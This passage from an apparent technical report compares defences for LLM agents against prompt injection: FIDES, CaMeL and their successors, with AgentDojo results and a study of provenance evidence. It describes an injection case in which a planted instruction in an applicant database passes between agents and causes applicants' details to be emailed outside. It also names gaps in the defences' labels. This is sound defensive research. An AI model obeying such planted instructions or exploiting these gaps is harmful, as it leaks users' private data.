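AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, some with prompt injections in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last row is the average across areas, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

| Area | Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
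|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 20 | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 16 | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 21 | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 97 | 82% | 41% | 52% |

The ordinary agent completed half as many tasks under the rules, and hiding data in variables recovered about a quarter of the lost tasks. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or read data it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, made better use of the variables.

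Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With FIDES and its rules, three attacks succeeded by AgentDojo's count, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and ruled out all three. They didn't count attacks that changed only the text of an answer, so a planted instruction could still spoil a summary. They also labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Anyone deploying FIDES would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where attacks will come from.

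Reports on CaMeL agree about its security but not about how much it reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its AgentDojo performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The test connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have affected its score.

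CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched off CaMeL's policies on data, which would probably lower completion further. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the whole plan before it had any results, whereas an ordinary agent could have added a step later.

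In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and they cite a large public competition in which people found attacks that worked on every leading model tested.

### The 2026 successors

Earlier tests may overstate how much the rules hinder agents in practice. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that companies rarely let an unprotected agent act alone. Many agents ask a person to approve each important action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule.

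Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES and gave its planning model information about the labels and rules. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks without asking for human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an agent that asks for approval before every important action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks.

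Prudentia can also ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving ten tool calls. But if the user misses a planted instruction in the email, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a CaMeL plan before any tool runs. It follows every path through the plan and can reject the plan if, for example, one path sends a message to an untrusted recipient. The privileged model then gets a description of the failing path and can repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops in its analysis, so it may reject some safe plans.

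Labels can get lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, but the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The first agent treated the summary as untrusted data, then pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

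Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes another labelling system whose labels also reach the next agent only through channels that the system controls.

### What the shop would have to annotate and trust

Someone has to label the shop's data, write a policy for each tool and add a wrapper that labels the tool's results. Some labels require guesswork, as when Costa and colleagues assumed that only an email's sender and recipients could read it, although someone might have forwarded it. CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, because the model writes the code to process the results before it has any. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools,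 but they must update the descriptions and wrappers when the tools change.

A tool that runs arbitrary commands is harder to handle. The label on a tool's result has to cover everything the tool might have read, and a script might read any file its account can open, so the safe label for its output is close to "everything". CaMeL and FIDES also apply their rules before the tool call, so they can block the script from starting but can't stop it from contacting a server later. Both assume that the tools are trustworthy. In the original orders run, neither would record that the script had opened customers.csv, so the shop would still need a recorder in the operating system.

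The labels' reliability also depends on the software that carries them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features that make strong guarantees difficult. One known weakness is that a variable's label can fail to reflect a condition that affected its value. Suppose a plan sets `reminder` to "no", then changes it to "yes" if a customer owes money. If the customer owes nothing, the second assignment never runs, and `reminder` can keep the harmless label of a constant even though "no" now reveals that the customer has no debt. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind, and that multi-CaMeL inherits the problem.

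The FIDES guarantee covers only data that passes directly from one value to another. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from the choice. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such indirect leaks too would block too many useful actions.

CaMeL and FIDES are therefore application-level instrumentation and need the same upkeep as Flowcept's decorators. Unlike with an ordinary log, the agent's tool calls have to go through the labelling software, so a wrong label or policy may let data out or stop the agent from working, whereas a forgotten decorator only means a missing record.

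### Citations and tests of influence

A label lists what may have influenced a value, which can be far more than what did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and defined nine relations between the items and steps in a run. Four of them separate questions that people often confuse:

- **Use:** the software gave the item to the model.
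- **Derive:** the model produced the new content by transforming the item's content, for example by copying or summarising it.
- **Depend-on:** the step would have gone differently without the item.
- **Support:** the item's content justifies the claim.

An ordinary log records which data an agent used. Wang and colleagues point out that no amount of extra logging establishes whether an output depended on that data or whether the data supports it. Dependence and support are also separate, since a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a document can support a claim that the model would have made without it.

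A citation is the model's statement that a source supports its claim. The model may cite a passage it didn't use, or one that doesn't support the claim. To check for support, a person or another model has to compare the claim with the passage, but this doesn't show whether the passage influenced the answer.

An ablation test removes an item from the saved context and runs the model again. Suppose an agent's report on the orders mentions Yorkshire, and the shop wants to know whether this came from a customer record. The shop runs the model ten times with the record and ten times without it. If the model mentions Yorkshire nine times with the record and once without, the record very probably influenced the answer. One run of each would be weak evidence, because a model's replies can vary even with the same context.

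Ablation can miss a source when another source supports the same output. If two customer records both mention Yorkshire, removing either one alone may not change the output, just as BayTours stayed in the travel query's result without its Santa Cruz tour. Testing every combination would reveal such sources, but 20 items have more than a million combinations.

An influence test can also make labels narrower. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work in which software estimates which messages influenced a reply, then generates a new reply from only those messages. The new reply needs only those messages' labels, because the model didn't receive the other messages. FIDES could use this method, but Costa and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

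*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines a finished run and estimates which sources influenced each action. In a comparison with FIDES, 140 test cases contained a source that had no influence on the action. FIDES wrongly reported influence in 94 of them and NeuroTaint in one. But NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 cases designed to confuse it with several sources on the same topic, while FIDES was wrong in nine. NeuroTaint missed three of 40 cases in which a source had indirectly influenced the agent's choice of action, and FIDES missed 23 because its guarantee doesn't cover such influence.

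| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saved context | The model received the item | Whether the item had any effect |
| Information-flow label | Which items could have reached the value through the flows the system tracks | Which of those items had an effect |
| Citation | The model named the item as a source | Whether the model used it, and whether it supports the claim |
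| Comparison of claim and source | Whether the item supports the claim | Whether the model used it |
| Repeated ablation | Whether removing the item changes the output | Whether another item could have had the same effect |

Only labels can stop a leak as it happens, because the other kinds of evidence help only after the model has replied. An investigator can use ablation to narrow down a long list of possible sources if the agent saved the full context and the same model version is still available. The saved context also needs protection from edits. Wang and colleagues found no report of tamper-evident records in any of the systems they compared.
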